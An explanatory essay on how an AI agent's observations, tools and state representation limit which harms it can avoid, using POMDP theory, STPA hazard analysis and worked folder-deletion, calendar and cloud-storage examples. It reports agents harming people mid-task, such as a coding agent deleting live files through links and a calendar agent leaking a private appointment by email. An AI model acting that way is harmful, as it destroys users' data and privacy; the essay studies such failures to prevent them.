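# How observation and tool design decide which harms an AI agent can avoid

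## Why an agent cannot avoid a harm it cannot tell apart

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly receives information about its surroundings and chooses actions to reach a goal. Examples include robots that steer by camera and language models that edit files or book flights for a user. An agent's interface consists of the information it receives and the actions it can take. Engineers design that interface when they decide which sensors to fit, which commands to offer and what each command returns when it finishes.

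The design of an agent's observations and tools limits which harms it can avoid. Suppose that deleting one folder is harmless, deleting another destroys someone's work, and the two look identical to the agent. No amount of skill or goodwill will help it delete only the harmless one. It can delete both, spare both, or look for more information. Accidents with agents also have other causes, such as weak reasoning, bad incentives, and permissions much wider than the task needs, and it may be hard to tell which was at work in a given case. The argument about missing information, however, can be stated exactly.

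### The parts of an agent

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The *state* is everything about the world that affects what happens next, whether or not the agent sees it. An *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the agent at a given step, possibly late or distorted. An *action* is anything the agent can do at that step, a *reward* is a number that scores the result, and a *policy* is the rule that determines the agent's next action from what it has seen. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe a robot in an office building. Its state is the corridor junction where it stands. Its observation is what the junction looks like, and sometimes a T-junction looks like an L-junction. Its actions are moves and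 turns, which sometimes overshoot.

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, explains that the model has no memory between calls and cannot carry out actions. Engineers turn it into an agent by adding tools and a scaffold. A *tool* is a function the model can call to read or change something outside itself, such as a file system or a database. The *scaffold* is the software around the model that gives it tools, runs its calls and manages its *context*, the text the model is given when it chooses its next action. Hugging Face uses "scaffold" only for the instructions, tool descriptions and memory, and calls the loop that runs the calls a "harness". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude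 models, treats the two words as synonyms. The broad sense is more useful for questions of safety because a fact can be lost anywhere in this software.

Suppose a user asks such an agent to clear old folders from a disk. The scaffold puts the request and a description of each tool into the context. The model writes a call to the tool that lists files. The scaffold runs the call and adds the text it returns, called the tool response, to the context. The model then reads the longer context and writes its next call, perhaps a deletion, and the cycle repeats until the job ends. *Policy* here means the behaviour of the model and scaffold together. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), a study of research agents, splits the policy into a model part and a scaffold part. In that study's environments, the agent gets information only from the tool descriptions and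 the observations its calls return.

The agent's record of its work can also differ from the state of the world. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that finishes with "Your flight has been booked", but the task has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database.

### Acting on a partial view

The standard model of an agent with a partial view is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling and colleagues define it by six items:

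- S, the set of states of the world;
- A, the set of actions;
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- R(s, a), the expected reward for action a in state s;
- Ω, the set of possible observations;
- O(s′, a, o), the probability that the agent observes o when action a has led to state s′.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, so knowing the past as well would not help predict it. The agent tries to maximize its total reward over time, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

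The agent has access only to its history, h = (a₀, o₁, a₁, o₂, …, oₜ), which consists of the actions it has taken and the observations that followed them. Its policy therefore has the form π(a | h), the probability of action a given history h, and does not take the state s as an input.

Researchers now apply the same model to language-model agents, with small changes. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), the set of actions includes both tool calls and text replies, so a question to the user counts as an action. *NeSyFS* (2026) adds that an agent in use, as opposed to one in training, observes neither the state nor the reward. An agent that has just destroyed live data therefore observes no penalty, only the text the deletion tool returns. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) points out that a language model acts on φ(h), the text the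 scaffold produces from the history, rather than on h itself. φ loses information whenever the scaffold cuts or summarises a long record.

### When two states look the same

Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, gave the name *perceptual aliasing* to the overlap between the states of the world and an agent's internal picture of them. One state may produce several pictures, depending on where the agent is looking. One picture may also stand for several states, and this is the case that matters for harm. Chrisman (1992), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing*, gives the example of a robot that can see only forwards. Whether it should back up depends on whether there is a battery charger behind it, but the view ahead is the same either way.

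Aliasing interferes with learning even when the best action is the same in the states the agent confuses. Whitehead and Ballard showed this with eight positions in a row, the last of them a goal worth 5,000, and a discount factor of 0.8. The third position is then worth 2,048 and the sixth 4,000, and the right move from both is towards the goal. If the agent treats the two as one position, it learns a single value between 2,048 and 4,000. Stepping back from the fourth position then looks attractive, because the merged position often leads to the square next to the goal. A standard learning algorithm keeps leaving the best policy and returning to it.

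Memory removes some aliasing. Chrisman uses a predictive model to keep track of things out of view, so a robot that has just passed the charger can still take it into account. Kaelbling and colleagues use a *belief state*, a probability for each possible state, which the agent updates after every action and observation. In one of their examples, an agent is equally likely to be in any of three identical squares. After it moves east and does not find the goal, the probabilities become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45, although every square still looks the same. But a belief state only summarizes the agent's history, so the agent still cannot distinguish two situations if its whole history is the same in both.

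An agent cannot selectively avoid a harm when two states, s and s′, would give it the same observations with the same probabilities up to the moment of the harmful action, whatever it did.

1. At the start the agent has the same history in s and in s′, for instance the same request and the same tool descriptions.
2. The policy π(a | h) depends on the history alone, so it gives each action the same probability in both states.
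3. Whichever action follows, the next observation has the same probabilities in both, so every longer history is as likely in s as in s′.
4. The previous two steps repeat until the moment of decision. The probability of the harmful action, call it q, is therefore the same in s and s′.

This argument holds however the agent arrives at its policy. A larger model or better values may change q, but will change it equally in both states. Acting at random doesn't help much either. Kaelbling and colleagues note that a robot that sometimes acts at random can do better among look-alike corridors than one that always makes the same move, because it escapes loops. With a single irreversible action there is no loop to escape, and choosing at random only averages the results of the two fixed choices.

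Whitehead and Ballard called aliasing "a blessing or a curse". An agent that ignores irrelevant differences has far less to learn, so designers group states on purpose. But aliasing is harmful when the same action has different consequences in the merged states.

### What a signal is worth

Return to the agent that is clearing old folders. Deleting an old folder gains 1. In 2% of cases, though, the folder is a link to live data, and deletion follows the link and costs 20. Leaving a folder alone is worth 0. The listing shows only names and dates that carry no hint of the difference. (The set-up has a real counterpart in a September 2026 incident: according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, an agent treated links as ordinary folders and followed them into live files.)

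An agent that deletes blindly can expect, per folder,

0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.58.

The figure is positive, so an agent that maximises expected value will delete, even if it knows perfectly well that about one folder in fifty will turn out badly. Now let the listing flag links. The agent deletes ordinary folders, leaves links alone, and can expect

0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98.

The flag is worth the difference, 0.40 per folder. If the agent has to run a slower command or interrupt the user to get the information, a reliable check is worth making when the loss from the delay or interruption is less than 0.40. This follows the usual rule for the value of information, which Kaelbling and colleagues also apply, that information is worth gathering when the improvement it brings exceeds the loss from gathering it.

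If the live data are more valuable and the penalty for a wrong deletion is 200, blind deletion has an expected value of 0.98 − 4.00 = −3.02, so the best blind policy is never to delete. This loses no data but clears no folders. The flag would restore the full 0.98. Without it, the best policy destroys some live data when the penalty is below 49 and leaves every folder uncleared when the penalty is above 49.

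| Cost of deleting live data | Value of blind deletion | Best blind policy | Value with a flag | Worth of the flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.58 | Delete | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| 49 | 0 | Either | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 200 | −3.02 | Never delete | 0.98 | 0.98 |

In general, if a link turns up with probability p, a good deletion gains G and a bad one loses L, then a perfect flag is worth the smaller of pL, the expected harm it prevents, and (1 − p)G, the expected value of the work it makes possible. A clean safety record is therefore weak evidence by itself that an agent can see the links, because an agent that has stopped deleting folders would also have one.

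An unreliable flag is worth less than a perfect one. If it is right 85% of the time for both links and ordinary folders, an agent that deletes only unflagged folders can expect 0.98 × 0.85 − 0.02 × 0.15 × 20 = 0.773, so the flag is worth about 0.19, less than half as much as a perfect one. If the harm from deleting a link is 200 instead of 20, the same flag is worth about 0.23, while a perfect one is worth 0.98.

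The 85% comes from a puzzle that Kaelbling and colleagues call the tiger problem. An agent faces two closed doors, one hiding a tiger, with a penalty of 100, and the other a reward of 10. Opening a door at random has an expected value of (−100 + 10)/2 = −45. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and indicates the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. Starting from complete uncertainty, the best long-run policy is to listen until the tiger has been heard behind one door two more times than behind the other, then open the other door. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the difference has to be five. So a poor signal can be good enough, provided the agent can repeat it with little penalty and the errors are independent. In software the errors are often not independent. For example, a listing that leaves out the link flag will leave it out every time the agent runs it.

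### Five ways to miss a harm

The simplest case is *no signal*, where nothing the agent receives distinguishes the link from the folder. The aliasing argument then applies in full.

With a *late signal*, the agent learns the distinguishing fact only after it has acted. For example, a deletion tool might remove a folder and only then report that the folder pointed to the live database. Before the deletion, the agent had observed the same things it would have observed with a harmless folder, so for that decision a late signal is no better than none. It may still help the agent decide about the next folder or restore the database from a backup.

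A *lost signal* is one that reached the agent but later dropped out of its context. Chattopadhayay and Halder mention the usual cause: the context window is too short for the history, so the scaffold substitutes a summary. The link flag may have been in a listing at step 3, but by step 60 the context might contain only a note that the agent found forty old folders. Different histories then lead to the same context. Adding the flag to the listing would not help, because it was already there.

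Sometimes the agent knows the relevant fact but has no safe action. If the tiger problem had a tiger behind each door and the agent had to open one, it would lose 100 even if it knew about both tigers. In the folder example, refusing is safe but leaves the job undone. A tool that removed a link without touching its target would let the agent clear the remaining 2% of folders too, raising the expected value from 0.98 to 1.00. That gain is small only because links are rare in the example.

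The final case is the *disregarded signal*, in which the flag is in the context and a safe action is available, but the agent deletes the live data anyway. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) describes a language-model agent as forming an internal representation of what it has read and producing a policy over the available actions. In this description, a fact can be in the representation without affecting the policy. Aliasing does not excuse the deletion, because the agent had the information it needed. The fault lies in reasoning, training or incentives, though a more prominent flag might help.

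When a signal is missing, late or lost, the model's context at the moment of decision contains the same text in the harmless case and the harmful one. A disregarded signal is different because the text does differ between the two cases, but the model behaves the same way in both.

### Where the argument is weaker for language models

The proof assumes that the two states would produce the same observations whatever the agent did. That may well be true for a robot with one fixed camera, but it is often false for a language model with a command line, because the model can infer which state it is in, run tests or ask.

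Inference can work from slight evidence. A language model learns a great deal about computers in training, so it might infer that a folder named "current" among dated backups is likely to be a link. If a wrong deletion does 20 times as much harm as a right one does good, deletion stops being worthwhile once the chance of a link passes 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. A name that raises the estimate from 2% to 5% therefore changes the best action. In such a case the two states were never fully aliased, because the names differed and the model had learned what the difference suggested.

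Agents were probing their environments before language models existed. Whitehead and Ballard separated overt actions, which change the world, from perceptual actions, which change only what the agent sees of it. Their system took four perceptual actions before each overt one and learned where to look as well as what to do. A coding agent does something similar when it prints the targets of all links before deleting anything, or when it asks the user a question. The claim that an agent cannot avoid a harm selectively therefore holds only if no check or question it can practically use would distinguish the harmful state from the harmless one. One uninformative tool response does not establish this, because other parts of the interface may still reveal the difference.

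Asking and probing can help an agent avoid these harms, but only to a limited extent. Asking about every folder takes fifty questions, on average, to catch one link, and a user may stop reading them. Some probes cause the damage they were meant to prevent, as with the robot Kaelbling and colleagues mention, which learns it is in a dead end by crashing into the wall. The agent must also suspect that there is something to look for. Whitehead and Ballard describe this as a dilemma, because an agent must represent the relevant parts of the world to learn a task, but must already know how to do the task to know which parts are relevant. Pretraining eases the dilemma for language models by giving them general knowledge that links exist. It helps less with facts specific to one company's systems, such as which folder a nightly billing job reads.

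There is also evidence that language models use partial information poorly. According to Chattopadhayay and Halder, agents typically commit themselves while the evidence is still ambiguous, swing to one hypothesis after a single informative observation, and drift as their context grows. They had a separate program compute the belief state and showed the model only the resulting probabilities. On the tiger problem and a simulated network attack, this earned more reward and produced more consistent decisions than six alternatives, including a model that tracked its beliefs in ordinary prose. Since the environment's observations had not improved, the result supports weak reasoning as a rival explanation for some accidents. However, the program relied on an accurate model of each small environment, and no such model exists for a company's file server.

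The same work shows why the aliasing argument holds in only one direction. If two situations give an agent identical text, it has the same probability of taking each action in both, but it may still fail to respond sensibly when the text differs. A language model can act differently on two histories that justify the same belief because their order or formatting differs, and some commercial services return varying output for identical input even at the setting meant to remove randomness. So if an agent deletes one link and leaves another, this does not show that it could tell either link from a folder.

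## Listing the harms and the signal each one needs

A designer who wants an agent to avoid harm selectively has to know which facts separate the harmful cases from the harmless ones. Safety engineers start with what must not happen and work back to what a controller needs to know to prevent it. A designer who starts with the available data instead will overlook any fact that nobody recorded. A storage service, for example, offers names, sizes and dates, but whoever chose those fields had other purposes in mind.

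### From a loss to the feedback that prevents it

The most relevant method here is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers use in aviation and other high-risk industries. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) treats safety as a control problem. A *controller*, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. Accidents can happen even when every part works as specified. In one of the handbook's examples, a car rental company fitted an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When ferries in Washington state carried the cars with their engines off, the devices disabled them as designed, and the ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived.

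In outline, the analyst works through five questions:

1. What are the *losses*? Everyone with a stake in the system names what they value, and the analyst turns each value into a loss, such as an injury or a leak of sensitive information.
2. What are the *hazards*? A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. "Two aircraft too close together" qualifies. "Brake failure" does not, because it names a cause.
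3. Who controls what? The analyst draws the controllers, their commands and the feedback each one receives.
4. Which commands are unsafe, and when? An *unsafe control action* is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context. It can be missing when needed, harmful when given, badly timed, or wrong in duration.
5. Why would a controller do that? The answers are called *loss scenarios*.

For an interface, the important part of the fourth question is the context. Automatic braking is right during landing and dangerous during take-off, so the brake controller needs some way to tell the two apart. Leveson and Thomas call the controller's internal picture of the situation its *process model*. To derive the feedback a controller needs, they start with its duty, identify the facts its process model must include, and then choose sensors that supply those facts. For example, the brake controller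 has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it must detect that the aircraft is skidding, which requires wheel speeds and a motion sensor.

A process model can go wrong in four ways. The feedback may be false, the controller may misread or ignore it, it may arrive late or never, or the design may not provide it. Most of these correspond to the disregarded, late and absent signals described earlier, but false feedback is new. For example, an aircraft's wheels can skim over the water on a wet runway without spinning up, so a controller with working sensors may register the aircraft as still in the air.

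A Google system had two such gaps. In a 2024 article for USENIX, a computing association, Google's engineers describe a program that trims the computing quota of any internal service that consistently uses less than its share. The unsafe action is to cut a quota below what the service needs. The engineers had focused closely on the program's calculations and less on the usage figures it received. In 2021 the program received a wrong figure for a critical service and calculated a quota far too small. It delayed the cut for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but it notified no one. It then applied the cut, which caused a significant outage.

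The engineers say that feedback paths are often less well understood than control paths, and that their analyses found hundreds of scenarios and took a few engineer-weeks each. Leveson, who devised STPA, reports that it found every scenario the older methods found and many more. Because these judgements come from the method's inventor and an enthusiastic adopter, they are better evidence that STPA finds real gaps than that it finds nearly all of them.

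### A calendar agent and its requirements

Researchers have recently begun to apply STPA to advanced AI systems, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models that call tools. Its example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes, using three tools that list events with their details, change an event, and send email. A user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent's email to colleagues reveals details of the appointment, even though there is no attacker and every tool works.

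The analysis starts with the people affected, here the user and the other attendees. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. Attendees value timely news, so another is a delay in hearing about changes. The designer then asks which behaviours could bring about each loss, decides which losses matter enough to address, and writes requirements. Doshi and colleagues arrive at two:

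- A notification contains only the essential details of the event, and nothing private unless the user has authorised it.
- Whenever the agent changes an event, it promptly notifies all the other attendees.

Both requirements are needed, because an agent that never sent email would satisfy the first and fail the second. But a language model may interpret such sentences differently each time, so Doshi and colleagues turn them into rules that software can check. An event's details must be kept from people who do not attend it, anything derived from those details is at least as private, and no email may contain data that must be kept from its recipient. Each change to an event must lead directly to one email per attendee.

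After this step, the decision depends on whether Bob attends the appointment, which can be checked against a list, rather than on whether the appointment is sensitive, which a model may fail to infer from the title. However, the rule also stops the agent from telling Bob about a clash with a harmless team lunch unless the user confirms.

Software outside the agent would intercept each tool call and apply the rules. It would block some calls, require others, let safe ones through, and ask the user about the rest. Doshi and colleagues tested the design in Alloy, a modelling language whose analyser searches every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The analyser quickly found a leak in the model without the rules but found none after they were added, and harmless sequences such as rescheduling a meeting and emailing the participants were still possible. The model assumes the data is labelled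 correctly, so a real system could still leak information if a calendar's attendee list were out of date. Doshi and colleagues restrict the method to agents with a narrow task, because it is hard to write precise requirements for an agent that might do anything.

### Seven properties to check

The kind of signal that will help depends on the character of the harm. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) uses seven properties to classify *negative side effects*, the undesired effects an agent causes in addition to the intended ones. In one of its examples, a self-driving car drives through a puddle at full speed and soaks a pedestrian. The seven properties work well as a checklist, and the right-hand column below adapts them to interface design.

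| Property | Range | Question for the designer |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | How much is a signal worth? |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Would a report after the action still help? |
| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | Does the agent have a safe way to finish the task? |
| Frequency | Common or rare | Will ordinary use turn the harm up before launch? |
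| Stochasticity | Certain or probabilistic | Does one harmless run prove anything? |
| Observability | Full, partial or none | Which fact reaches the agent, and when? |
| Exclusivity | Blocks the task or does not | Will a failed task reveal the harm? |

Observability is the property the designer can influence most, because it depends on the agent's sensors and on how the agent represents the state. Saisubramanian and colleagues distinguish observing an effect from recognising it as a harm. A robot may detect a scratch it has left on a wall but have no information that scratches are unwelcome. Similarly, a file listing that names Maria as the owner is of little use unless the agent also has the rule that Maria must agree to a deletion. The list should therefore pair each fact with the rule that makes it relevant.

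Exclusivity explains why many harms escape notice. People investigate when a side effect stops the agent from finishing, but they have no reason to look if the disk is clear and the agent reports success.

### Harms to what people know

The side effects considered so far are changes to the world. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) points out that an agent can also change what other people know or believe without being asked. It can create a false belief, for instance by moving something when nobody is looking. It can leave people ignorant, for instance by changing a password so the account's owner can no longer log in. Creating a true belief can also do harm, for example by revealing a surprise party.

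Klassen and colleagues tested the idea in a small simulated kitchen. A robot takes utensils and dishes from two cupboards to cook a meal, and a person comes in later to fetch either the utensils or the dishes. The person cannot see into closed cupboards and did not watch the robot. Each action has a penalty of 1. A robot trained only on its own task left everything in the nearer cupboard, and a person who wanted the dishes lost 7 extra points searching. A person who looked in only one cupboard never found them. The researchers then changed the robot's reward to include the result the person could expect, given what that person had and had not observed. The robot now put everything back where it had found it, which added 4 to its own penalty, and the person lost no extra points.

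Another version had a wet floor with a warning sign. The person could see the sign but not the water. A robot that took the direct route knocked the sign over, and the person slipped, which carried a penalty of 10. This happened even when the robot's reward included the person's welfare, if the calculation assumed that the person could see everything. The robot avoided the harm only when its reward accounted for the person's limited view. The experiments are tiny, and the researchers wrote the person's possible behaviours by hand, but the results show that a full record of the physical state can omit the deciding fact, which here is what the person can see.

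### A table for a cloud-storage agent

Suppose a company of twenty people uses an agent to maintain its cloud storage. The agent frees space, sorts files and moves old material to cheaper storage. Its listing tool returns each item's name, size and date of last change. A separate details tool returns an item's owner and, if the item is a link, its target. The agent can also copy, move and delete items and send messages to staff. Each row below is the kind of entry a designer would write for a real company.

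| Harm | Deciding fact | Where the record is | Does the agent get it before acting? | Safe action it enables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a colleague's work | Who owns the folder, and whether they agree | Owner in the file details; agreement often nowhere | Owner only if it calls the details tool; agreement only if it asks | Ask the owner, or keep to the requester's own files |
| Wipes live customer data as "test" data | Whether a running service uses the folder | Settings of the company's servers, outside the storage system | No; it has only the folder's name to go on | Clean the test copy and leave the live one |
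| Destroys the last copy | Where the backups are, and whether they can be restored | Backup program's settings and logs | No | Make a separate copy first, then delete |
| Deletes live files through a link | Whether the item is a link, and to what | The storage system itself | Only if it calls the details tool | Remove the link and leave its target |
| Moves a file while someone is editing it | Whether anyone has it open or has unsaved changes | The service's active sessions; offline edits stay on a laptop | No; the listing shows only changes already saved | Wait, or move it overnight |
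| Runs up a large bill | Price of the operation, and the budget left | Provider's price list; the company's accounts | No; the bill comes next month | Choose a cheaper option, or ask above a limit |
| Leaves staff convinced that a moved file is gone | Who relies on the old location | Access logs, in part; people's habits | No | Leave a pointer and tell them first |

Most of these rows describe a command that does harm when the agent gives it. The other types of unsafe control action add more rows. The agent might fail to delete a former customer's data by a promised date, delete an original before its archive copy is complete, or stop halfway through a move and leave a project in two places. Each has its own deciding fact, such as the deadline or whether the copy is complete.

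The repairs vary widely in difficulty. Showing links requires one more field in the listing. The distinction between live and test data is recorded in another system, so someone has to connect the two systems. A colleague's agreement may be known only to that colleague, and no tool can return it until the agent asks or the company starts keeping a record. A designer who started with the available fields would probably have found the link and the owner and missed the rest.

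Even a recorded fact may be a poor substitute for the fact that determines whether an action does harm. A folder's owner field may name the person who created it, who may have left two years ago. A backup may be logged as successful even though nobody has ever managed to restore it. Its location matters too. If a project's only backup is in one of the project's subfolders, an agent can confirm that the backup exists, then delete the project folder and destroy both. Facts also go out of date. Someone can open a file in the second between the agent's check and its move, so a move command that fails on open files is safer than a separate check.

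STPA is a worst-case method, so it ignores likelihood when identifying unsafe actions. But the designer needs likelihood to decide which signal to build first. By the earlier formula, a perfect flag is worth the smaller of the harm it prevents and the work it makes possible. Suppose a good action is worth 1. If one file in ten is open and a clash does 2 units of harm, the flag for open files is worth 0.2 per file. If one folder in a hundred is the last copy and losing it does 500 units of harm, the expected harm is 5 per folder, but the flag is worth only 0.99, because an agent without it should not delete at all. The last-copy flag is still worth more, so the designer should build it first and withhold deletion until it exists.

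### Harms that nobody listed

Nobody can list every harm in advance, as Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge. They cite a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, a problem that emerged only when the product reached Asia.

STPA reduces the difficulty by keeping the early lists short and abstract. Leveson and Thomas suggest no more than about seven to ten hazards for a whole system. An analyst of the rental-car device did not have to think of ferries to write down "a driver cannot move the car when necessary". But the device lacked a signal that a ferry was carrying the car, and an analyst would list that signal only after thinking of ferries, so it is possible to complete the list of losses but not the list of signals.

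One reply is to penalise large changes of any kind. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the general form as

R(sₜ) = R_spec(sₜ) − λ · d(sₜ, bₜ),

where R_spec is the reward the designer specified, bₜ is a baseline state, usually the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing, d measures how far the actual state is from it, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The designer does not have to name the vase for the agent to have a reason not to break it.

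Doing nothing is a safe baseline for a cleaning robot but a disastrous one for a car on a motorway. An agent rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt may then put it back to return the world to the baseline. A storage agent could likewise free space and then restore the files. Comparing each step with inaction from the previous step removes that incentive, but it also removes the incentive to close a door the agent has opened, even if wind coming through it will knock something over. λ is also hard to set where small actions have large consequences, because a high value stops the agent from acting and a low one allows harm.

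A more basic limit is that the measure d can register only changes in what the agent's state representation includes. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that this is often only the features relevant to the task. If the representation contains a folder but not the database behind a link, deleting the database counts as the loss of one folder. With an impact penalty, the designer doesn't have to say which changes are bad, but the state representation still has to include whatever might change.

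An agent can also refuse, or ask, whenever it doesn't know a relevant fact. Doshi and colleagues let a tool label data as "unsure", which can trigger a request for confirmation. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a stricter scheme by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in which the agent first tries to finish the task without changing any feature it is uncertain about. If it can't, it asks a person which of those features it may change. This gives some protection against unlisted harms, because the designer lists what the agent may alter and the agent leaves everything else alone. In the storage example, the agent would treat a folder with no known owner as somebody else's.

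The drawback is again the number of questions, as Doshi and colleagues also warn. A default also works only if the agent has a field that can be blank. An agent without a field for "link" has no unknown value to stop at, unless the rule is to leave alone any item whose type has not been confirmed.

Testing can add to the list before anyone is hurt. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) start with losses and hazards for a delivery drone, then look for loss scenarios by experiment, because nobody can read the control rules directly from a neural network. They add noise to the drone's sensors, hide up to half its field of view, delay its observations and vary the wind, then use what they find to change the training. They offer no formal guarantee. Language models can help draft the analysis, but the drafting software also has hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies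 STPA to one such tool and identifies hazards that include emailing a report before validation errors are resolved.

After launch, developers need to add the harms that incidents reveal to the list. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) says one possible cause of an incident is an agent's poor view of its tools, for instance when it cannot see all the logs from code it has run. The paper recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools so that investigators can test such explanations.

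A company can also use public incident records to add harms to its list. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of failures, attacks and demonstrated weaknesses. In 92 of them something went wrong without any attacker, and 87 of those involved real harm. All 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a test suite for agents, depend on an attacker, so a harm list drawn only from that suite would have no row for an agent that deletes the wrong folder by itself. The registry cannot show how often such failures happen, because it holds only the cases that somebody disclosed and the researchers found, but a single well-documented case can be enough to justify a new row.

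## Choosing the state variables of a trained agent

When engineers train an agent by reinforcement learning, they have to turn the list of harms and deciding facts into a list of inputs. Before training starts, they choose the numbers the agent will receive at each step, such as its joint angles or a patient's blood pressure, and the agent learns a policy that depends only on those numbers. A user can tell a language model about a rug halfway through a job, but a trained controller with no input for rugs cannot receive that information.

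Ten yes-or-no variables describe 1,024 states and twenty describe more than a million, so with each added variable the agent needs experience across more states. Engineers therefore leave some variables out, and each omission merges all the states that differ only in that variable. A rule that groups states in this way is a *state abstraction*, and φ(s) denotes the group that contains state s.

### When two states can share a group

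*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) groups existing methods of state abstraction under five criteria. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a POMDP in which the agent observes the whole state. Two of the criteria use Q^π(s, a), the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows policy π, and Q*(s, a), the same total if it then acts as well as possible. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) lists what each criterion guarantees for planning, where a program computes the best policy from a known model, and for Q-learning, where the agent estimates Q* by trial and error.

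| Criterion | Two states may share a group if | Planning with the groups | Q-learning with the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | Every action earns the same reward and has the same chance of leading to each group | Optimal | Optimal |
| Same Q^π | Every action has the same value under every policy | Optimal | Optimal |
| Same Q* | Every action has the same value if the agent acts optimally afterwards | Optimal | Optimal |
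| Same best action and value | One action is best in both and is worth the same in both | Optimal | Optimal, though the estimates may never settle |
| Same best action | One action is best in both | Can be worse | Can be worse |

The looser criteria further down the table merge more states. Walsh and colleagues give the example of a grid with four state variables: two coordinates, a colour and a counter. The colour affects only the penalty for an action that never helps. The same-Q* criterion keeps the colour and both coordinates, the same-best-action-and-value criterion keeps just the coordinates, and the loosest keeps only one coordinate, which is too little to plan with. An agent that never takes the useless action loses nothing when the colour is dropped, but an agent that might take it by mistake can no longer tell how large the penalty would be.

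Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, studied the loosest criterion. They call a variable *policy irrelevant* in a state if one action is best there whatever value the variable takes. A small example with two variables, X and Y, shows why an agent may still need such a variable to learn the best action. At X = 0, action A gives no reward and leads to a state with value 3, while action B gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state with value 1, so A is better by 3 to 2. B is a best action in both later states, so an agent can behave optimally without observing Y. But only Y distinguishes those two states, so an agent that learns without it treats A and B as leading to the same state and learns to take B for the extra reward. Learning fails for the same reason in Whitehead and Ballard's row of eight positions, where the merged positions share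 a best move but differ in value.

A variable may also be irrelevant only some of the time. Jong and Stone found that in a simulated taxi task with 500 states, the passenger's destination matters only once the passenger is on board. And if two inputs record the same fact, each is irrelevant while the other is present. An engineer who tests inputs one at a time, then removes all those that made no difference, will remove both and lose the fact.

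The test for irrelevance is weak when harms are rare. It involves training the agent repeatedly, 25 times for the taxi, and treats a variable as irrelevant unless there is statistical evidence that it matters. To save computation, it examines only the states visited in a small number of trial runs. A hazard that occurs once in a thousand runs would probably not appear in them, so the test would treat the variable describing it as irrelevant.

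### Merging states that are only similar

Exact matches are rare in practice. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, worked out how much reward an agent can lose if states share a group whenever their Q* values differ by at most ε for every action. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ, the loss is at most

2ε / (1 − γ)².

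In the proof, errors of size ε build up over time, so the value of an action in the merged model can be wrong by as much as ε/(1 − γ). The agent may overrate one action by that amount and underrate a better one by the same amount, so it may choose an action that is worse by twice that amount. It may do this at every step, which contributes another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, the largest possible total reward is 10. An ε of 0.01 then limits the loss to 2, but an ε of 0.05 limits it only to 10, so the bound rules nothing out. With γ = 0.99, the bound rules nothing out once ε reaches 0.005. The bound is even weaker if engineers compare rewards and transitions instead of Q*, because it then depends on the number of states. For 100 states and γ = 0.9, it is informative only when ε is below about 0.000055. These are worst cases, and actual losses may be much smaller. The bound also assumes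 that a program has found the best policy for the merged model. Starre, Loog and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* that comparable guarantees were missing for agents that learn their model from the merged observations.

### A harm the reward leaves out

In these results, "optimal" and "loss" are relative to the reward the designers wrote. If that reward omits a harm, an abstraction can satisfy all the criteria perfectly and still merge harmless states with harmful ones.

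Suppose a robot pushes boxes across rooms. The direct route takes 4 steps and a detour takes 6. In 30% of rooms a rug lies across the direct route, and the robot soils it by crossing. If the only reward is −1 per step, the direct route is worth −4 and the detour −6 in every room. Rooms with and without rugs then have the same rewards and transitions, so they satisfy even the strictest criterion. The engineers can drop the rug variable with ε = 0 and a guaranteed loss of 0, and the robot will soil a rug in 30% of rooms.

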